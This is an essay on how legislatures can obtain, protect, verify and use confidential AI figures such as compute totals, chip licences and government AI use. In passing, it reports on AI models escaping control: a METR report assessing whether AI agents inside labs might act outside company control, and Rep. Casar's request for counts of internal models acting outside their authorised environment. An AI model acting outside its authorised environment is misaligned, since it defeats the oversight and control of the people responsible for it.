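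Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can request federal records. The act's fourth exemption, reproduced in a *Statutory Appendix* on the Supreme Court's website, lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information obtained from others. Other exemptions protect some law enforcement records and anything that another statute keeps secret. Companies can also go to court to stop a release. The aerospace manufacturers Sikorsky and Pratt, for example, sued to stop a Pentagon agency from releasing its assessments of their quality control. The D.C. Circuit (2010), a federal appeals court, found that the agency had not applied the commercial exemption properly and told it to reconsider. Agencies can avoid such lawsuits by withholding anything doubtful, which makes them cautious about publishing. However, they cannot use the exemption to withhold information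 from Congress, as the law firm Covington (2022) points out.

A clause in title VII of the Defense Production Act, the law BIS planned to use for its compute survey, protects companies' answers to such surveys. A separate clause covers the data that BIS collects on "offsets", the side benefits, such as local manufacturing work, that American arms companies promise to foreign buyers. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Sec. 701.5 Confidentiality*, BIS may not publish a company's offset data without its written consent, but it may use combined data in a summary report to Congress. An aggregate report on AI would be very similar, and the same bureau would probably write it. The act's main drawback is that its powers are temporary, so a lasting duty to report on AI would need a permanent statute. In the May 2025 text on GovInfo, the government's publishing site, most of title VII, including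 the clause on surveys, was due to expire on 30 September 2025 unless Congress renewed it.

In the European Union, Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to keep the information they collect confidential. *Recital 167*, in the act's preamble, lists the interests they must protect, including trade secrets, national security and legal proceedings. In *Secrecy Without Oversight*, Gauci (2025), a lawyer in Malta, argues that the article favours companies because a company can simply assert that something is a trade secret, while an authority may request only data that is "strictly necessary". Gauci proposes giving companies 30 days to justify a claim of secrecy, after which the regulator would automatically see the data in a secure setting.

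Gauci relies on a 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice about a credit-scoring company that had refused to explain an automated decision to the person it affected. The court held that trade secrecy did not automatically justify a refusal, and that an authority or court had to weigh the claim. The case concerned an individual's rights, so it applies only indirectly to compute figures. The criticism also applies less to frontier developers, because the AI Act separately lets the Commission demand information from them and fine them if they refuse.

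Gauci argues more persuasively that the act fails to distinguish between publishing information and showing it to a regulator in confidence. Legislators are neither the public nor regulators, and Article 78 does not mention the European Parliament. Members who wanted to read a company's compute notification would therefore have to rely on the Parliament's general arrangements with the Commission for confidential documents.

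### Secret from the public, open to Congress

American statutes often bar publication of sensitive information but make an exception for Congress. Congress has sometimes had to add the exception later. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had resisted giving Congress such information, so Congress amended the secrecy clause in drug law, effective from 1990. The FDA could no longer use the clause to withhold information from either house or its committees, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA's Ability to Protect Trade Secrets from Congress Is Constrained*.

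The outbound investment law covers American investments in foreign technology that could threaten national security. Under the U.S. Code's *§4588 Exemption From Disclosure*, the Treasury must keep companies' filings secret but may give them to Congress. It may also publish anonymised data if that serves national security. Under the toxic substances law, *15 USC 2613* requires the Environmental Protection Agency to give an authorised committee everything it has collected if the committee asks in writing. The U.S. Code's *§130c Nondisclosure of Information* lets defence officials withhold foreign governments' sensitive information from the public, but does not authorise them to withhold it from Congress.

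| Information | Release to the public | Access for Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Company data under the chemical weapons treaty | Only in the national interest, normally after 30 days' notice to the company | Required if a committee's chair or ranking minority member asks in writing |
| Outbound investment filings | Barred, apart from exceptions such as anonymised data | Permitted |
| Data on toxic substances | Restricted if it is a trade secret | Required if an authorised committee asks in writing |
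| Foreign governments' sensitive information | Officials may withhold it, with reviews after 10 or 25 years | The law gives no authority to withhold it |

The difference between "required" and "permitted" would matter a great deal in a dispute. A Treasury Secretary who did not want to share investment filings could argue that the outbound law permits disclosure but does not require it, and the committee would then have to issue a subpoena. An official could not make that argument under the chemical weapons law, which requires disclosure.

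Under the chemical weapons law, a company can normally object and get a hearing before officials publish its data, and officials must tell it their decision at least ten days before the release. An official who knowingly leaks protected data can go to prison for up to five years, according to the U.S. Code. These rules would suit AI figures well. Combined with the outbound law's permission to publish anonymised data, they would cover both the public and the confidential parts of a report.

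### What Anthropic published and what it removed

In autumn 2026, Anthropic published some of its figures for investors and withheld others that outside researchers had examined. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, so US securities law required a detailed prospectus. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the October version showed that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year, including $2.38 billion on serving customers. It also named Anthropic's large suppliers and gave the size of each contract, including about $161 billion in rent to Broadcom and at least $110 billion to Amazon. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that a later version put long-term commitments, mostly for computing, at $900.9 billion.

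Anthropic did not publish how its capacity is split among chip types, how much electricity it uses, or how it decides whether capacity goes to research or customers. However, Tom's Hardware calculated that training, research and internal use took at least $5.93 billion in those six months. If an hour on one chip cost $2, and the chips had the same speed and utilisation as in the earlier training example, that money would buy about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. The estimate would double at $1 an hour and halve at $4. A competitor could therefore estimate Anthropic's total research compute fairly well, but not how much of it went into any one model.

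METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to measure how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's list of what it saw, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes training compute, scores of unreleased models and about 15 staff interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Its full report was about 100 pages long. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could speed up other developers.

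Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. This is a good argument, because a list of the techniques that save researchers the most time would help every competitor and could not be taken back. Anthropic also let METR see far more than the law required. If companies could not redact such reports, they would probably let evaluators see less.

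But the public has to trust METR's judgement more than is ideal, as METR acknowledged. Anthropic's own summaries are not a full substitute for the private data. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version and other internal data, and found that the public one understated the acceleration. Only someone who had seen the private data could have known this. Legislators now have to decide whether to slow AI development with less evidence than METR, a small nonprofit, had.

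Anthropic does not redact every report so heavily. Earlier in the year, METR had assessed a different risk, that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act outside the companies' control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. The heavier redactions in November may reflect the subject, since an explanation of why research is getting faster is more useful to a rival than an account of how agents might misbehave.

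McCandlish's argument is strong for research methods but weak for compute totals. Investors can already read what Anthropic spends on computing, and even the redacted METR report reveals that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. The argument is also about publication, and a committee that read the full report in a secure room would not be a competitor, though it could leak the contents. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the company for the full report. A committee could reasonably request the compute figures for all its members but let only a few technical staff read about the methods, to check whether METR's conclusions follow from them.

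### From the public to a handful of leaders

Legislatures control the risk of leaks mainly by limiting who can read a report. The figures in the table are examples of what each group of readers could receive.

| Readers | Suitable AI figures | Main disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Ranges, counts and older totals | Competitors and hostile states can read them too |
| All members | Exact totals, in a secure reading room | Hundreds of people could leak them |
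| One committee | Licences and compute by company | Other committees may need the same figures |
| Members and staff cleared for secret material | Military uses and classified tests | Few of them may understand AI |
| A few leaders | AI in covert operations | They cannot consult colleagues or most staff |

Ordinary members of Congress often have no better access than the public. In August 2026, Representative Greg Casar led dozens of members in asking OpenAI and Anthropic about security incidents involving their models. Both companies replied, but in a letter to Anthropic on 2 September, Casar (2026) complained that it had not released its logs or said how many times in the past year a model used internally had acted outside its authorised environment. He made much the same complaint about OpenAI's logs in *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security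 Lapses* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026).

Logs may contain sensitive details of a company's systems, but a rival could learn very little from a yearly count of escapes. Casar could not compel an answer without a committee subpoena. As TNW noted in August, every fact Congress was asking about had come from a blog post by the company responsible.

Members of Congress can read classified material without a security clearance because of the office they hold, though in practice the executive decides who receives the most sensitive papers. Their staff do need clearances, which can be a serious problem when a report contains technical figures. A member may have to read an annex on model tests alone in a guarded room, without taking notes out or getting help from the one adviser who understands the tests.

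Canada vets the members of its National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians, who come from both houses, and gives them top secret clearances. The 2017 act that set up the committee stopped members from claiming parliamentary privilege if they were charged with revealing what they had learned. A law professor challenged this rule in court. Vetting makes officials more willing to share evidence, but it gives the executive some say over which legislators can see it.

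### Intelligence committees in Washington and London

By law, the US president must keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant ones that are still being planned. For a covert action in extraordinary circumstances, the president can at first tell only eight people: the leaders of both parties in each house and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. A committee could use its general right to information to ask how many AI models the spy agencies use. The eight leaders might learn that a model had helped plan one covert operation, but they would have little basis for judging how often this happened.

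The British equivalent is the Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC), which has nine members from the two houses of Parliament. The prime minister nominates them after consulting the leader of the opposition, and each house then votes on its own members. The members choose their chair. Ministers can withhold some information from the committee, such as details of sources and methods, on national security grounds. The committee also has little power to examine ongoing operations unless the government agrees.

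The ISC must send each report to the prime minister before publishing it. After consulting the committee, the prime minister can remove anything that would harm the work of the intelligence agencies, and the committee cannot overrule that decision. The committee marks each deletion with asterisks so readers know where something is missing. If the ISC reported that the signals intelligence agency GCHQ used 40 AI models to select targets for surveillance, the public might see only that it used "\*\*\*".

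The prime minister can also affect when a report appears. The ISC sent its report on Russian interference to Boris Johnson in October 2019, and he did not clear it until after the December general election. Parliament then had to appoint a new committee, which published the report in July 2020. The committee's members have some independence, however. That month they elected Julian Lewis as chair instead of Chris Grayling, whom the government was widely reported to prefer. Johnson's party expelled Lewis from its parliamentary group, but he remained chair.

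American committees have a stronger formal power to publish. If the Senate or House intelligence committee votes to release classified information, the president has five days to object in writing. If he does, the committee can ask its full chamber to vote on publishing anyway. The House committee used this procedure in 2018 to release a memo about the surveillance of a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign, and Trump did not object. Committees more often negotiate. The Senate committee voted in April 2014 to seek the release of a summary of its report on CIA torture, then argued about redactions with the White House and the CIA until December.

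Under the export control law, a committee can release confidential licence records without giving the president a chance to object. Congress can therefore publish a company's chip order more easily than it can publish a military use of the same chips. This difference seems right, though companies might disagree.

### When members object to secrecy

Legislators sometimes reveal secrets without permission. In Britain, Article 9 of the Bill of Rights 1689 protects what members say in parliamentary proceedings from challenge in court. In 1938, an MP named Duncan Sandys drafted a question to the war minister that included secret details of a shortage of anti-aircraft guns. Officials raised the possibility of prosecuting him if he did not name his source. A Commons committee concluded that the courts could not punish a member for disclosures made in proceedings, although the House could. An MP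 who read out a secret figure on military AI in Parliament would have the same protection, but might not be shown secret figures again.

The US Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause gives similar protection for legislative acts. In June 1971, Senator Mike Gravel called a meeting of a subcommittee on public buildings and read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court held in 1972 that the clause protected Gravel's conduct at the meeting, but not the arrangements for a private publisher to print the papers. A member who put a licence total into a hearing record would therefore be much safer than one who texted it to a reporter. Either could still face censure, lose a committee seat or, in theory, be expelled by a two-thirds vote.

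Leaks sometimes inform the public when formal procedures fail, but they are a poor way to publish statistics. A leaker usually picks the number that helps one side, and readers cannot see how it was defined or which figures were left out. Each leak also gives officials a reason to share less with legislators next time, including those who followed the rules.

If the president claims executive privilege over a figure, members may never see it. Courts have generally held that the ordinary privilege for government deliberations covers advice and opinions more than facts. The privilege for communications with the president is broader and can cover a whole document, including the facts in it. A table of chip approvals might therefore be privileged in a memo to the president but probably not in a BIS database, so a committee should ask for the database.

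Questions about the reasons for a decision are harder to answer without revealing advice. In June 2026, House members from both parties asked what analysis officials had done before imposing export controls on Anthropic's models, according to The Washington Post. The administration could give the date of each decision and the models it covered without revealing advice. It would have a better claim to withhold an adviser's recommendation, though Congress needs to know the reasons to judge whether the policy makes sense.

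### What a member can do with a secret figure

A member who has read a secret figure can still use it when voting, propose an amendment, press officials in private or ask auditors to investigate. These are real powers, especially for the chair of a committee that controls an agency's budget. But the member has to persuade colleagues who have not seen the evidence, and voters cannot tell whether the member acted sensibly.

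Suppose a confidential annex showed that the largest training run had used 3 × 10^27 FLOP. A member could propose raising a legal threshold from 10^26 to 10^27 without giving a reason. If the member explained that the old threshold was now far too low, listeners would learn roughly how large the run had been. Even refusing to comment on the figure can reveal something if the member comments on every other one.

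Members can also ask a question in public when they already know the secret answer. In March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked the Director of National Intelligence, James Clapper, whether the National Security Agency collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir" and added "not wittingly". Wyden knew this was false but could not say so, and the public learned the truth only in June, when newspapers published documents from the contractor Edward Snowden.

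Some legislators avoid this position by refusing to be briefed. In 2024 Pierre Poilievre, then Canada's opposition leader, declined the clearance needed to read secret findings on foreign interference, arguing that the rules would limit what he could say in public. Critics replied that party leaders need such information to deal with risks in their own parties. A member offered secret figures on AI would face the same choice, and might reasonably hesitate to accept them if they already had good information from the press.

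Intelligence agencies sometimes write a report in two parts, with a less sensitive version below a "tear line" that readers can detach and share more widely. An agency could do the same with an AI annex by giving members a few sentences they were free to repeat, such as "the largest run was above 10^27 FLOP". Members could then explain a vote without having to judge for themselves how much they were allowed to say.

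## Whether reports arrive, can be checked and are used

Congress asks for so many reports that nobody has a complete list. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressionally Mandated Reports* (2020) found more than 3,000 reporting requirements in the laws that a single Congress passed in 2017 and 2018, and its keyword search probably missed some. A yearly report on AI would compete with all of these for attention.

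### Late and missing reports

*International Commitments* (2026), an audit of the State Department by GAO, Congress's audit office, has some of the best recent figures on late reporting. Since September 2023, the department has had to send Congress a monthly list of the non-treaty international agreements that US agencies have concluded or that have taken effect. GAO checked the 311 agreements that the department reported between October 2023 and March 2025. Nearly a third were reported late after being concluded, after taking effect, or both, by an average of 2.3 monthly lists. One agreement from 4 November 2024 should have been reported to Congress in December but wasn't reported until the end of March 2025.

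The department reported two-thirds of the agreements on time, which is a respectable record, but the count leaves out any agreement it never reported. Other agencies have 15 days to send their agreements to the department, which does not track who is late. A yearly AI report that combined returns from several agencies could easily have the same problem. Lawfare noted that the department did better with the 88 non-binding agreements, even though it has had to report binding ones since 1972 and the requirement for non-binding ones was new.

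Some reports required by law never arrive. A law that President Trump signed in December 2019 required a report every six months on the use of military force, with the first due in June 2020. His administration never sent one, and President Biden's sent its first in March 2022, according to Just Security. Presidents guard their war powers closely, so administrations are probably better at sending routine statistics. But chip licences for China and military uses of AI are also politically sensitive, and an administration might be just as slow to report them.

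Legislatures elsewhere have similar trouble. British departments were slow to publish records of their algorithmic tools even after the government required them to. But the House of Commons publishes how often each department answers members' written questions on time, so MPs can see which ones are slow. *The Politics of Police Data* (Cook and Fortunato, 2022) argues that American police forces often fail to report important data, including killings by police, partly because state legislatures lack the capacity to oversee them. If that is right, a legislature with few staff will have trouble getting reports as well as reading them.

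### What the public can see

In December 2022 Congress passed the Access to Congressionally Mandated Reports Act. An agency that sends a report to Congress must also send a copy to the Government Publishing Office (GPO) 30 to 60 days later, for publication on the GovInfo website. Before the act, congressional staff sometimes had to phone an agency repeatedly to find a report that was only a few months old, according to the watchdog group POGO. By 2026 GPO had published more than 1,000 reports from 90 agencies.

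That is still a small part of what Congress has asked for. The Congressional Data Coalition's *Evaluating CMRA Compliance* (2026) compared 1,057 published reports with 3,297 requirements on a list kept by the Clerk of the House. Only 266 requirements, or 8%, had a matching report. This share is lower than the ratio of reports to requirements (32%) because many of the reports answered the same requirement or one that was not on the list.

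The 8% figure depends on how reports are matched to requirements. When the researchers matched them by legal citation alone, they found reports for only 92 requirements. They reached 266 by having a language model propose matches, which they checked against other evidence. Some of the missing reports may be exempt, and agencies may have sent others to Congress without sending GPO a copy. The figure therefore measures how complete the website is, and Congress may well have received far more reports.

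The Clerk's list also has gaps. The researchers found no entry for 395 of the published reports, and four agencies were missing altogether. The Congressional Data Coalition's *Interview with Dave Zvenyach* explains that the Clerk lists only reports addressed to the House or Senate and leaves out thousands that go directly to committees.

The most important reports on AI do not have to appear on GovInfo. The 2022 law exempts any report that must go to the armed services, intelligence, appropriations or foreign affairs committees, according to *"Access to Congressionally Mandated Reports Act" Implementation Guidance* (Young and Halpern, 2023). The exemption covers Commerce's yearly report on chip licences, which goes to House Foreign Affairs, and the Pentagon's reports on autonomous weapons waivers, which go to the defence committees. The Congressional Record's daily list of reports to each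 house also omits those sent directly to committees.

The exemption would not apply to a report addressed to Congress as a whole, such as the incident totals in the proposed FRONTIER Act, though the agency could still remove classified or confidential material. The chair of a committee that receives a report can ask GPO not to publish it, but GPO must then publish the chair's letter, according to GPO's *Congressionally Mandated Reports* (2024). The public would at least know that the report existed.

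### Patrols and alarms

Legislators may not read a report that does arrive. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) offers a well-known explanation, based on two ways of supervising an agency. In a "police patrol", legislators examine a sample of the agency's work on their own initiative, looking for violations. With a "fire alarm", they write rules that let citizens, companies and interest groups examine the agency's decisions and complain about them, and step in when someone complains.

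McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators sensibly prefer responding to complaints ("fire alarms") to looking for violations themselves ("police patrols"). Members on patrol spend most of their time on decisions nobody objects to, and can still miss violations outside their sample. When members respond to a complaint, the person complaining has already done much of the work of finding the problem, and may remember the help at the next election. Congress can therefore look inactive while supervising agencies fairly well.

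Reading a yearly AI report is a form of patrol, so the theory predicts that most members will ignore it in a quiet year and look for it after a scandal. The H200 licences fit this prediction quite well, since the House Foreign Affairs Committee published the records only during the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive. But this is weak evidence, because members who had studied the applications earlier could not say so in any detail.

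Alarms also work only if someone outside the agency can see the problem. Journalists, researchers and rival companies watch chip sales, but very few outsiders can see a classified military system or a training run inside a company. This seems to me a strong reason to require routine reports on both.

 The two methods also help each other, because the public part of a report gives journalists and campaigners figures to raise an alarm about.

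Later work qualified the theory. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, asked when legislators can learn from what others tell them. An alarm is easier to believe if the person raising it would be penalized for lying. Nvidia has a reason to understate the risks of selling to China and its critics may overstate them, so a committee needs its own figures to check both. Hall and Miler (2008) pointed out that interest groups also help friendly legislators after raising an alarm. Chip companies have the resources to do this, but most people whose visa applications were screened by an algorithm do not.

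Other scholars reply that Congress patrols more than the theory suggests. In *Keeping tabs on the executive*, Selin and Moore (2023) counted staff reviews and requests to GAO, as well as hearings, by two oversight committees from 1999 to 2021. They describe a House investigation of a Border Patrol Facebook group in which staff read posts and emails, used auditors' work and published their findings without holding a hearing on it. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) also note that committees devote considerable resources to monitoring agencies, and Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, finds that oversight significantly affects what agencies do.

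An AI report could therefore influence an agency without any visible reaction from Congress. But a count of oversight activities does not show whether anyone reads statistical reports. GAO's *A Systematic Management Approach Is Needed for Congressional Reporting Requirements* (1981) found that nobody monitored how Congress used the reports it received, and there is still little direct evidence of how it uses them.

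### Checking a reported figure

A committee can compare a reported figure with several other sources, each of which covers only part of it.

| Source | What it can confirm | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Company accounts | Spending on computing and income from chips | The number and type of chips |
| Customs records | Value and declared destination | The final user, and smuggled chips |
| Electricity demand | Roughly how many chips a site could run | What the chips are doing |
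| Outside estimates | Total production and stocks | Changes smaller than the margin of error |
| Whistleblowers | Figures that someone changed or left out | Anything the person did not see |
| Government audits | Whether an agency's records support its figures | Most records held only by companies |

Company accounts are a good place to start when checking reported chip sales, because executives of listed American companies can go to prison for knowingly certifying false accounts. But the accounts give sales in dollars, which are hard to convert into a number of chips. If a company sold $30 billion of chips at an average price between $25,000 and $40,000, it sold between 750,000 and 1.2 million chips.

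An accurate customs record may not show where goods end up. Feith (2026), a former White House official, told the Senate Banking Committee about an indictment alleging a $2.5 billion scheme to move servers with restricted Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia. In such a scheme, the record of the first shipment would correctly show Malaysia as the destination.

Electricity demand sets a rough limit on the number of chips a site can run. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, a 100-megawatt data centre can run about 71,000. If each needs between 1.2 and 1.7 kilowatts, the limit is between about 59,000 and 83,000. That is accurate enough to catch a company that declared 20,000 chips while using the full 100 megawatts. To estimate the site's computing power, the committee would also need to know the type of chip, because newer chips do more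 work with the same electricity.

Estimates of Chinese chip production show how uncertain outside figures can be. Feith cited an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026. The top of this range is 2.6 times the bottom. Townhall counted Huawei chips shipped, not B300 equivalents, and put the total at 572,000 in the first half of the year, or about 1.14 million a year at that rate. Feith put Nvidia's leading chips at five to eight times the power of Huawei's best, so a full year of shipments at that rate would equal roughly 143,000 to 229,000 B300s.

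The two ranges barely overlap, but both could be right, because many of the shipped chips may be older, weaker models or may come from stocks made earlier. Huawei is far behind on any of these figures, since the Institute for Progress put American production at 6.89 million B300-equivalents. But Huawei could double its output from one year to the next and stay within the institute's range, so a committee could learn little from it about whether export controls were slowing the company down.

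Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling has an even wider range, from 290,000 to 1.6 million chips, which Feith gives in H100-equivalents. The median is about 660,000, or roughly a third of China's total computing power. If the estimate of China's other computing power is correct, smuggled chips could make up between 18% and 55% of the total. Legislators cannot tell from this whether smuggling is China's main source of computing power or a much smaller one.

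Whistleblowers can explain why a figure is wrong, which an estimate cannot. They can also disclose figures that official reports may omit. For example, a source told CBS News how many chip investigations the Commerce Department had open, a number the yearly licensing report doesn't have to include. Insiders may know only one part of an organisation or have a grudge against it, so a committee should use their accounts mainly to decide which records to request.

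Auditors can examine those records systematically. GAO's October review of Pentagon AI projects found missing risk checks that the department had not volunteered. Britain's National Audit Office does similar work for Parliament and reported in 2024 that 37% of the 87 public bodies it surveyed had deployed AI. But audits are slow. The Pentagon took an average of 54 days to check GAO drafts for sensitive information and 74 days for security reviews, against a deadline of 30 days. Auditors also work mainly from government records. GAO could check whether BIS had added up its licences correctly, but it would probably need new legal powers to compare a developer's compute figure with its chip logs.

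### What makes a duty bind

A reporting duty is legally binding if it is in a statute, but not if it appears only in a committee's report on a bill. Agencies often comply with the non-binding duties anyway to stay on good terms with the committee, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How Are Reporting Requirements Submitted to Congress?*. Presidents sometimes dispute even binding duties. The Brennan Center for Justice's *Coalition Letter Urges Biden Administration to Comply With Congressional Reporting Requirements* objected to a statement Biden issued when signing a defence bill, and argued that Congress may make military funds depend on reports.

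Fines work better on companies than on agencies, which would pay them with public money. They also have to be large. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, but that is less than Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure every half hour in the first half of 2026, so a company would probably worry more about the publicity than the fine. The European Union's fines are a percentage of worldwide turnover, so they grow with the company.

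Requiring a named officer to certify reports can work for both companies and agencies. Someone who has to sign a figure, and could be punished if it is false, will normally ask to see the evidence first. But lawyers may narrow the wording until it is safe to sign but not very informative.

Congress can also withhold money until a report arrives. The fiscal 2026 defence law held back travel and other funds until the Pentagon produced an independent report on missile defence that Congress had required two years earlier, according to the Progressive Policy Institute's *The Good the Bad and the Ugly in the NDAA* (2025). The Senate's bill for fiscal 2027 would limit travel funds until the Pentagon reports on how it buys software, according to Field's *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (2026). Travel funds are a good target because cutting them inconveniences senior officials without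 stopping a programme that legislators want.

It is hard to tell how well withholding money works. A guest on Federal News Network described bills that withhold money over reports from as long as five years ago, which suggests that some agencies can tolerate the pressure. But Congress uses the threat mostly against agencies that have already resisted, so their poor record does not show that the threat fails. The State Department's record is more discouraging. Congress banned spending on unreported international agreements in 1988–89 and again in 2005–07, and for two decades required a yearly explanation of late reports, but GAO still found late reports in 2026.

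Some duties, such as the yearly chip licence report, apply only if Congress provides the money. BIS could probably compile that report from its existing records within its ordinary budget, so refusing to produce it would be hard to defend.

A duty to report is harder to ignore when an official cannot act without reporting first. For example, the Congressional Research Service notes that the Secretary of the Navy may waive a limit on how long ships can stay deployed overseas by notifying the defence committees. The AI OVERWATCH Act would apply this method to chip licences, but the method is less useful for a yearly total because no decision depends on reporting one.

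Subpoenas are slower and more confrontational. The Rio Times' *US Democrats' Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026) points out that the chairs of the House Oversight and Judiciary committees need only consult the senior minority member before issuing one, but cannot force an administration to comply. A subpoena also obtains only information that already exists. If nobody at an agency has counted its AI systems, the committee may get thousands of contracts and have to count the systems itself.

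Outsiders can occasionally enforce a duty to report in court. In 2020 President Trump missed a 1 March deadline for a report on his legal authority to use force, and released it after a group sued in June, according to Protect Democracy's *In Face of Lawsuit, President Trump Releases Report on War Powers Authority*. The law required a public version of that report. Outsiders would probably find it much harder to sue over a report that only a committee was entitled to see.

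### The burden on agencies and companies

Agencies have reason to complain about the number of reports Congress requires. New reporting requirements for the Pentagon rose from 513 in fiscal 2000 to 1,429 in fiscal 2020, according to GAO's *Defense Management* (2022). Officials needed three to six months to find the requirements in new laws and assign them to offices. If Congress gave the Pentagon 180 days to report on AI, most of that time could pass before anyone started writing.

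Congress causes part of this delay. In *A Report on Reports* (2019), Pentagon officials Kenney and Smith explained that defence laws and committee reports used more than 80 terms for a reporting requirement and scattered these requirements through at least 4,000 pages a year. Later laws amended the requirements, so officials sometimes had to read more than five acts to work out what one report should contain. Congress has already spread the reporting requirements for autonomous weapons over three defence acts, and adding requirements for other military AI in the same way would make them harder to follow.

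The same officials noted that agencies delivered most reports on paper to a few people, so other members could ask for information that Congress already had. They proposed printing each report's cost at the bottom, which would be useful because GAO found that the Pentagon had little data on how long its reports took. One provision in the fiscal 2027 defence bills would eliminate about 40 reporting requirements, less than 3% of the number that Congress added in 2020. Under a 2024 law, agencies list reports they consider outdated or duplicative, though an agency may be tempted to list a report only because it is embarrassing.

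A frontier developer already has its compute figures, so most of the work of reporting them would be legal review and reconciling different definitions. That work would grow if California, New York, Illinois, the US federal government and the EU each required slightly different figures on different dates. Itemised reports on government use take more work, because an agency may first have to find out which AI systems its offices use.

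### Who would read the report

Some members of Congress doubt their ability to deal with AI. At a House roundtable in April 2026, they asked about chatbots handling government data, fake pornographic images, the war with Iran and whether the AI race might destroy humanity. Representative Maxwell Frost, the senior Democrat on a House subcommittee, said he had no faith in Congress to set sensible limits, according to the Associated Press' *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026). These concerns are reasonable, but legislators need specialists to tell them whether a rise in reported compute is real growth or a new way of counting.

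Congress closed its technical advisory body, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1995. GAO now does some technology assessments, and the Congressional Research Service answers members' questions. Both can explain a published report well, but a confidential annex is harder for them to explain because the committee must agree to share it and the analysts may need security clearances.

Lau and colleagues report that more than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to use members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to assess the causes of AI incidents. The caucus could spread expertise among members, but it is an informal group without subpoena power, and the laws that give committees access to confidential records do not cover it.

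Expertise also helps less when committees divide the subject among themselves. The House Intelligence Committee missed the December interview with Jensen Huang because the Republican majority had removed it from the participating panels. *House Intelligence Committee Is Dropped From Jensen Huang Hearing* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that Republicans said the committee would hold a separate classified session, but Democrats replied that its chair had not yet formally requested one. The chair, Rick Crawford, worried that classified information could be disclosed in an unclassified interview. That concern is sensible, but members who receive regular intelligence briefings on chip smuggling had no chance to compare those briefings with Huang's answers.

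The staff of a select committee on AI could compare training compute with chip sales and government contracts, which no existing committee is well placed to do. Hakeem Jeffries declined in October to rule out such a committee, but some incoming committee leaders oppose it. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen, who backed a joint committee of both houses, lost the race for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer on 1 December. Schumer has not said whether he supports one.

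The committee leaders are protecting their influence, but they also have practical arguments. Standing committees write the laws on chips, defence and commerce, so they would still need the figures. A House select committee lasts only as long as the House keeps renewing it. Each new group of readers also makes a leak more likely. And the House would have to give the new panel jurisdiction over export controls before the panel could receive confidential licence records.

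Several people already have a claim to lead on the subject. Zoe Lofgren, who is in line to chair the House science committee, named AI as one of her three legislative priorities in FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump's science cuts 'more difficult'*. She also belongs to a five-member Democratic commission on AI, whose members have received large donations from people and groups linked to the industry, according to Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party's AI Plan*. These donations are a reason to give the minority party and its staff the same figures as the chair, although they do not prove that a member will be lenient with a company.
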